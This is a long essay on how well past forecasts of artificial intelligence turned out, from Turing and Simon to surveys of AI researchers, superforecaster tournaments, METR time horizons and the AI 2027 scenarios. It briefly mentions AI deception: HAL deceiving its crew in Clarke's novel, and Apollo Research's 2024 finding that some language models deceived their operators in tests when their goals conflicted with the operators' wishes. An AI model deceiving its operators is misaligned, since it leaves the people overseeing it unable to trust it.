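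Inventors and campaigners had a clearer reason to exaggerate. Edison told a newspaper in September 1878 that he had solved the problem of electric lighting, and gas shares fell. It took his laboratory until October 1879 to produce a lamp that lasted. He later underestimated alternating current, which his competitors sold, just as badly, and Clarke suspected that he was motivated more by money than by conviction. Clarke said that he and the other "propagandists for space flight" had themselves underestimated its cost, and that they would have given up if they had known the truth.

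The contrast between the Microsoft memos and Ballmer's remark about the iPhone suggests that the audience matters too. Gates and his colleagues wrote privately to decide where to spend the company's money, so an error could be expensive. Ballmer had similar knowledge, but he was speaking to a newspaper about a competitor's product. This is only one pair of cases, and Luu selected the memos because they were accurate.

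Only the effect of fame has been measured on a large group. Tetlock found in his 2005 study that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. His data could not show whether confidence attracts journalists or attention makes people confident. Luu describes how professional futurists can also benefit from the demand for experts. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, and hardly anyone will look up the other 480.

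If incentives matter this much, rewarding accuracy should improve forecasts. Tetlock's experts knew he would score them but keep their names secret, so even they had limited reason to try hard. Nobody has tested whether rewarding accuracy improves forecasts about technology decades ahead.

### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict by scientific methods what scientists will learn, because a person who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Since the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history either. He thought the argument also applied to a calculating machine, which could not work out its own future results before producing them.

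Clarke came close to the same view. In the 1962 version of his chapter on imagination, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints with some cuts, he wrote that "the real future is not logically foreseeable". His evidence was the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who described flying machines and fast ships without oarsmen though he could not have known how anyone would build them. This view is hard to reconcile with Clarke's advice to follow every trend to its logical conclusion.

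Popper's argument is sound for discoveries such as X-rays and fission, and it applies to sceptics as much as enthusiasts. When Comte said we would never learn what the stars are made of, he could not know what methods future scientists would find. But many forecasts do not depend on an unknown discovery. Clarke's satellite relay and Tsiolkovsky's rocket used published physics, so a competent reader could check whether they were feasible. Popper himself accepted that scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

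A trend can also let someone predict the effect of new knowledge without knowing what that knowledge will be. In 1965 Gordon Moore came close in forecasting how many components a chip would hold in 1975, though he could not have described all the techniques engineers would use to fit them. He assumed that engineers would keep solving problems at the same rate.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill tried to distinguish predictable inventions from unpredictable ones. He argued that people could have foreseen the car before anyone invented the petrol engine, because cars could have run on steam, but that they could not have foreseen radio. He also thought that scientists expect too many great breakthroughs and underrate what straightforward engineering can do with existing knowledge. He expected space colonies soon because they seemed to need only better engineering. They were physically possible, but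 nobody was willing to pay for them.

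## Forecasts of artificial intelligence that have come due

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the hard case in Popper's argument, because forecasters had to guess when other people would make discoveries that nobody could yet describe. In 1950 nobody could calculate whether a machine would ever hold a conversation, or what that would require. Many of the dates they predicted have now passed. Since 2016 researchers have also collected forecasts from hundreds of people at a time, so the record depends less on famous examples than it does for flight or spaceflight.

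### What the first researchers expected

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

No program came close to Turing's figure in 2000. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy just met it by fooling 10 of 30 judges, though its supposed age and poor English excused many bad answers. The first convincing success came in 2025, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and interrogators picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Turing was right that a program could succeed, but he expected it about 25 years too soon.

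Turing also wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, or about 125 megabytes. Many home computers had that much memory by 2000, but that amount was far too little. Meta's Llama 3.1, which also passed in the 2025 experiment, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times Turing's limit. He was much more accurate about how people would build such a machine, suggesting that they make something like a child's mind and teach it.

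Turing gave a different date in a 1952 radio discussion, when he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance of passing as human with no questions barred. Someone who scored that forecast instead would call him too cautious.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, allowed much less time. They made four predictions at a meeting in 1957 and published them the next year, according to Simon (1998). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. They reasoned from the speed of recent progress. One computer already played a fair game of checkers, and several others could play chess at a basic level.

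Simon and Newell's first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. It won by examining around 200 million positions a second, whereas Simon and Newell had hoped to succeed with programs that used human rules of thumb.

The second forecast was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but people had supplied the conjecture. The third, that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music, is too vague to assign a date of fulfillment.

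Simon's fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about programs. It had not come true by 1967 and still has not. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. Simon was not discouraged, and in 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

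In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine before 2000, one better than any person at every intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, because such a machine could design still better ones. He was wrong about the date, but he expected the machine to use a highly parallel artificial neural network, as today's leading AI systems do.

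The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside expert, did better than these builders on timing. His 1965 paper for RAND compared AI research to alchemy and attacked Simon and Newell's predictions. He argued that researchers could not reproduce human understanding by writing explicit rules, an approach that did stall. Dreyfus was less sound on chess. He had emphasized how badly computers played, but a program beat him in 1967.

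### Robots, HAL and Vinge

In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), set in 2015, a robot working on Mercury understands spoken orders and obeys three laws built into its brain. No robot of 2015 could do this. Companies now give AI systems written principles, but they have to train the systems to follow them, and the training sometimes fails. Asimov's non-fiction was more accurate. In a 1964 essay, he predicted that robots would "neither be common nor very good" in 2014.

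The computer HAL, in Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), talks fluently, plays chess, reads lips and runs a spaceship. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Good both advised the film-makers, so HAL's abilities reflect what leading scientists expected. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

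Computers could beat the best human players at chess by 2001, but they took about twenty years longer to converse fluently, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film was also wrong about the hardware, since HAL's memory fills a small room on its ship, while today's talking programs run in distant data centres that millions of people share. HAL's breakdown was a better forecast. In Clarke's novel, HAL starts to deceive the crew because its orders to keep a secret conflict with its duty to be truthful. In 2024, evaluators at Apollo Research found that several language models would deceive their operators in tests where the models' goals conflicted with the operators' wishes.

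Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction and taught computer science at San Diego State University. He made his forecast in an essay rather than a story, as Wells had done in *Anticipations*. In 1993 he told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

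The thirty years ended in 2023 without such a machine, but the wider range is not over yet. Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, as Clarke might have advised. He also thought science fiction writers were the first to find that they could no longer see past a certain point when they tried to extrapolate technology honestly.

### Always twenty years away

In 2012 Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the volunteer audits of Kurzweil, published a study of 95 predictions made since 1950 about when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

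Sotala and Armstrong also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, as Wise had found for earlier technologies, but they had misread a column in their data. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found the error, and Sotala and Armstrong accepted the correction.

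After classifying the forecasters properly, AI Impacts found that futurists and researchers working specifically on human-level AI gave earlier dates for its arrival than other AI researchers did. Presumably, the people who chose to work on it were those who thought they could achieve it soon.

The clustering of forecasts around twenty years is weaker evidence against recent forecasters than it seems. A forecast of twenty years was wrong in 1965, but in 2010 it meant 2030, which now looks reasonable. If every generation predicts twenty years, one will eventually be right without knowing more than the others.

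### What AI researchers told the surveys

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks, and 352 replied. The table compares four of their median dates with what happened.

| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
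| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2022 |

The researchers were slightly too cautious about language and programming, about 25 years too cautious about mathematics, and too optimistic about robots' hands. Because they erred in both directions, builders' enthusiasm alone doesn't explain their errors.

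Respondents' answers about AI in general depended on the question. Those asked when machines could do every task better than people gave a median answer of 45 years. Others, asked when machines could do every occupation, said 122 years. The two events are nearly the same, so at least one of the answers was badly wrong.

The forecast dates also changed quickly. In 2022 the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers in a larger survey gave the same odds for 2047.

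### Experts against superforecasters

Nobody gave novelists and scientists the same list of questions about the future. The closest thing is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on the four AI questions.

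| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But all four results came largely from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they count as fewer than four independent tests.

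Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. This is partly because the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Both groups expected cheaper hydrogen from renewable electricity and far more removal of carbon dioxide from the air than happened, and the experts were further off. They expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

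Individuals in both groups easily beat members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Everyone's forecasts combined were much more accurate than individual ones, but did not clearly beat the trend rule. People who were accurate on these short-term questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks.

Two forecasts about the Olympiad come closer to a comparison between a scientist and a writer. In an exchange that ended in early 2022, Paul Christiano, who had led AI safety research at OpenAI, gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist on AI who has also written long works of fiction, gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought it unlikely, and one question isn't enough to tell who is the better forecaster.

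AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42.

### A prize problem and an expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the views of 277 experts, collected in August and September 2025, on whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and only one had been solved at the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the median expert's forecast at a 60% chance by 2040.

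Murphy and colleagues noted that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. Some of the executives' forecasts have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public claims, counted one hit and four misses among the five it had settled by September 2026. The hit was the Olympiad medal. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that it would write 90% of code that year. In all four misses, the predicted date was too early. Because the website selects the most prominent claims, its 20% hit rate is not a fair estimate for executives in general.

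Forecasters also misjudged how soon AI would compete with them. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, said that language models could not match the best human forecasters on social and political questions. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest, and that the Forecasting Research Institute had found no statistically significant difference between the agents and skilled people on its own test. He works with a company that builds such agents, but the contest's rankings are public. He had also doubted that language models could produce new insights, but changed his mind once they could solve important open problems in mathematics. That progress makes the panel's 60% estimate for solving a prize problem by 2040 look cautious.

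The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's latest forecasts. They include dates, not yet reached, for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

### Extending a trend in task length

Trend extrapolation did best in Mullins's study of older forecasts. The most closely watched extrapolation in AI is based on a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

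METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the best horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by 20 months gives about six hours for November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The projection was too low by a factor of more than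 four, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it can be to judge a forecast before it is due. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, so it seems her January forecast was right and she doubted it too hastily.

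How much progress a doubling represents also depends on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

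AI's gains on verifiable tasks do not carry over to every kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

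### Scenarios between story and forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher trained in philosophy, has twice written a serious forecast in the form of a story. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as if it had already happened. EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project* traces the non-profit he later founded to this forecast.

He predicted large models trained on images as well as text, widespread use of chatbots, and intense public excitement by 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He also expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, very close to Epoch AI's estimates for the largest models of that period.

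He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances, as well as human experts in 2025, but a program from Meta already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He was least accurate about politics. He expected propaganda and censorship powered by AI to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described.

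The second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. Its five authors, including Scott Alexander, an essayist who has also written a novel, drew on trends, war games and expert feedback, and stated that their goal was "predictive accuracy". In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The authors later explained that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

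In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June, but its annual revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

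Two of the scenario's authors graded these predictions, so their results call for some of the same caution as Kurzweil's. They were much less generous to themselves than he was, however, and published all the predictions in a spreadsheet. One result depends on whether an error in the original work is corrected. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace in the graph they published, but at 104% of the pace in the model they had meant to use.

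Their dates then moved back and forth. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

The largest change came in November, after METR had studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's best estimate was about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier,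 the chance of such a speed-up was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

All of them now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The evidence is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

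Ramez Naam, a science fiction novelist who used to work at Microsoft, thinks such forecasts predict far too much progress too soon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real research. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*'s projections were more than 110 times either company's figure. Benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how much work AI can take over, even when forecasters predict benchmark results correctly.

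### Who was too fast and who was too slow

In the table, "too soon" means that forecasters expected an event earlier than it happened, and "too late" means that they expected it later. A dash means that they made no clear prediction of that kind.

| Forecasters | Feasibility | Timing | Form | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Right | About 25 years too soon | Right about learning, wrong about storage | – |
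| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Mostly right | About 30 years too soon | Wrong about chess | Wrong about psychology |
| Good, 1965 | Still open | Too soon | Mostly right | Still open |
| Kubrick and Clarke, 1968 | Mostly right | About 20 years too soon for conversation | Mostly wrong | Partly right about deception |
| Vinge, 1993 | Still open | First date too soon, outer limit still open | – | Still open |
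| AI researchers, 2016 | Mostly right | Too late on mathematics, too soon on laundry | – | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | – | Too late | – | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | – | Later still | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Right | Mostly close | Mostly right | Mostly wrong about politics |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Right so far | Too soon on most measures for 2025 | Mostly right | Right about revenue |

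Before 2000, scientists and novelists both predicted that machines would soon think, and both were decades too early. Their agreement is unsurprising, since Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The scientists were right about more of the details, such as learning and neural networks.

Since 2016, forecasters have most often underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Superforecasters may have made this error because they usually start from base rates and make small adjustments. That method works well when most things stay the same, but in 2022 AI was improving faster than it had in the past. Forecasts about robots and everyday work have more often overestimated the speed of progress.

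Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has perhaps the best record of any AI forecast that covered several years in detail. He was not building AI systems when he wrote it, and he worked as a storyteller would, working out each year before starting the next. But other people also wrote scenarios for the same workshop, and readers remember his because so much of it came true.

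## How much weight an AI forecast deserves

The audit of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein grew out of Karnofsky's argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had responded to that argument by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future. If they had done very badly, we would have reason to distrust long-range AI forecasts even if we found no fault in them.

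### Karnofsky and Luu

Karnofsky argues mainly that far more work goes into forecasts of transformative AI than went into the three novelists' predictions. The novelists predicted casually, giving little reasoning and no probabilities, yet 44% of their predictions with a clear outcome came true. Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that staff at Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, spent thousands of hours preparing. He expects these forecasts to be better bets than the novelists' predictions, but says that "equally good bets" would be enough for his case.

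Luu thinks Karnofsky graded the old predictions too kindly and that today's long-range forecasters repeat the methods of the futurists who failed. In Luu's view, today's forecasters reason from a few big trends they don't understand in detail, then attach a probability.

Luu's main example is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain and other biological benchmarks as guides, and projected when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Luu objected that the answer depended heavily on how far the price of computation would fall, and that Cotra was not a hardware expert. Luu argued that a complicated model built on a guess deserves less confidence than a plain guess, because the model hides how uncertain the guess is.

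Part of this criticism was mistaken. Luu had written that a sixfold increase in computing power raised the model's probability of transformative AI from 34% to 52%, which would make the model absurdly sensitive. Cotra's husband pointed out in *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a forum discussion, that the increase was about 860-fold, or three factors of ten. The model spreads its estimate over about 20 factors of ten, so we would expect a change of roughly 15 percentage points. Luu corrected the post. Cotra's husband also argued that the price of computation was a minor uncertainty compared with how much computation training would need.

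Later events have counted against both Cotra's forecast and Luu's criticism of it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the premises of Cotra's report "impressively correct" but its conclusion twenty years too late. His explanation, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, is that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated how quickly researchers would find ways to get the same results from less computation. That error made the forecast too cautious. Luu was right that one poor input can spoil such a model, but attacked the price of computation, which Cotra had estimated fairly well. Transformative AI has not arrived yet, so nobody can score the date itself.

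Karnofsky's claim about effort has little support in the older record. Kahn and Wiener's list drew on years of research but did only about as well as the novelists' casual predictions. One reader of Karnofsky's essay expected serious reports to do worse than the novelists, because their authors want to look respectable. Arb's data collector answered that the novelists were strongly biased too, towards being entertaining. The best evidence that effort helps comes from the training in Tetlock's forecasting project, but the project's questions were mostly short-range.

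Another objection is that the novelists were judged on much smaller claims. Asimov got credit for predicting telephones with screens and crewless landings on Mars. Karnofsky thinks AI may do scientific research far faster than people can, and that people may create digital copies of human minds. A correct prediction about telephones is little evidence that someone would be right about AI research or digital minds.

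Karnofsky's best reply is that he is asking for attention, which even a modest chance of such a large change deserves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), makes a similar argument about governments, which plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But the report also warns that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions. How much to spend still depends partly on the probability, which a hit rate doesn't establish.

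### Why a hit rate is not a weight

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster considers 100 possible developments, of which 20 will occur. The forecaster correctly predicts 60% of those 20 but also predicts 30% of the 80 that will not occur.

| | Occur | Do not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster asserts it | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Forecaster does not | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

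The forecaster's assertions are useful even though each will probably turn out wrong. Its hit rate is only 12 out of 36, or 33%, but it is twice as likely to assert a development that will occur as one that won't, so each assertion doubles the odds that the development will occur. Before hearing the forecast, we would give any of these developments a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Afterwards the odds are 2 to 4, which is a 33% chance.

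An assertion by the same forecaster doubles the odds we should give a development, so the hit rate would be 67% on developments that occur half the time and only 2% on those that occur once in a hundred times.

The objection about larger claims is therefore mainly about the starting probability. If someone thought transformative AI by some date was 1% likely before hearing any forecast, one assertion from this forecaster would raise their estimate to about 2%. Someone who started at 20% would move to 33%. Karnofsky and his critics could therefore agree about the novelists' record and still disagree about AI because they started from different probabilities.

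Nobody can do this calculation for Asimov or Clarke, because an audit of their writing shows the predictions they made (the top row of the table) but not the developments they considered and rejected. Forecasting tournaments do better because the organisers set the questions, including some about events that never happen.

### Shared reading and shared employers

Two forecasters like the one above, reasoning independently, would multiply the odds by four and raise a 20% chance to 50%. Ten would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the same 20% chance to 99.6%. Ten people who have read the same reports don't justify that much confidence.

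A standard formula shows how much the overlap matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors that correlate at r, their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. With ten forecasters and an r of 0.6, the formula gives 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, since even a million of them would count as fewer than 1.7. One equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a full 1.

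The formula applies to numerical estimates, such as dates, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no claims. If 1.6 forecasters each double the odds, a 20% chance rises to about 42%, not 99.6%. The correlation of 0.6 is also invented, and nobody can measure the real one until many more long-range AI forecasts have come due.

There are good reasons to think the overlap among AI forecasters is high. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project wrote *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* together, so it isn't an outside check on the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Cotra, who wrote the best-known model of AI timelines, later joined METR. RAND's report thanks Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, among others, for their comments. Colleagues who comment on each other's drafts can catch mistakes, but they can also come to share assumptions.

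Mistakes spread the same way. Sarma and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, although Armstrong and Sotala had accepted a correction to it years earlier. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

The report also treats the move towards earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computational models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because all three reflect the same new AI systems and the people who answer surveys can read the models.

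### Learning the weights

Recent research offers two ways to deal with overlap. One is to look for forecasters who make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied AI forecasts of world events, such as whether a politician would run for the Senate. They had five systems answer 113 yes-or-no questions from 2025 and tried every permitted way of averaging five forecasts.

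The best combination used four of the five systems. Removing Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate on its own, lowered the combination's score by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 0. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two made such similar forecasts that one could replace the other.

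Averaging forecasts reduces error only when the forecasts differ. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 80% and 40%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The average of their forecasts is 60%, which has a squared error of 0.16. If both had said 60%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

The result comes from one small set of questions, which Aitchison and colleagues used both to choose the best team and to score it. They treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact numbers. It would still be sensible to apply the lesson to people and look for a competent forecaster who works elsewhere and reads different things before asking a tenth colleague.

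The other approach is to learn weights from past performance. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) describes one method that scores experts by how much they improved the group's past forecasts and drops those who made them worse. Another method uses a single correlation for every pair of experts, as the formula above does. This is a practical compromise because ten experts form 45 pairs, and few groups have enough past forecasts to estimate each pair's correlation separately.

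Long-range AI forecasters have hardly any track record. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well, but they call extending this to long-range forecasts an open problem. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over five to eight years as more of its questions come due by 2030.

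### Four sources

Until then, weighting the main sources of AI forecasts is a matter of judgment. The table gives one reasonable set of weights, based on what each group knows, what it stands to gain and how similar forecasters have done in the past.

| Source | Knowledge | Incentives and conflicts | More weight on | Less weight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Unreleased models, budgets and plans | Company shares, investors, recruitment | Feasibility and form in the next year or two | Later timing, consequence |
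| Outside academics | Research literature, economics, history | Reputations and grants tied to a theory | Consequence, especially the pace of adoption | Timing, claims of impossibility |
| Superforecasters | Base rates, calibration | Scores for accuracy, but some sell forecasts | Timing of laws, elections and other familiar events | Feasibility and timing of new AI abilities |
| Scenario writers | Trends and how they interact | Attention, donors, a wish to warn | Form, overlooked possibilities | Exact timing, the whole story coming true |

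People who work at AI labs have the clearest advantage in knowledge. When Luu joined Google in 2013, he found that trends that had seemed hard to foresee from outside, such as the importance of mobile phones, looked fairly obvious from inside. But people with the same information still disagreed, and a competitor with that information missed the importance of deep learning for years.

The staff's conflicts of interest are just as clear. The companies that spend most on AI often make the boldest forecasts about it, and those forecasts help to justify the spending. The companies can also influence the evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. They say the mathematicians who contributed did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. A forecast that goes against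 the employer's interests therefore deserves extra weight. Even without these conflicts, builders such as Chanute and Hartree misjudged what people would do with their inventions.

Outside academics are most useful for forecasting what happens after a laboratory has built something. Economic historians know, for example, that American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after first adopting electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

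Academics' dates deserve less weight because they depend heavily on how the question is worded, as the surveys of AI researchers showed. When someone claims that AI cannot do something, the reader should check whether the argument covers methods that nobody has tried, because Newcomb and Rutherford were right about one method but wrongly ruled out all the others.

Superforecasters have the best incentives, at least on questions that someone will score soon. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for weighting their skill against experts' knowledge in forecasts of human-level AI. There is some evidence on shorter-term questions, however, part of it in the same report. In machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's experiment from 2021 to 2023, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress on mathematics and other tests. By the second year the experts were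 better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The two groups differed in the same way on AI in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' caution served them better on subjects that change less, such as carbon capture.

They can have a commercial interest too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes reports that AI will soon outperform superforecasters. It may be right, but the company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious reason to favor that conclusion.

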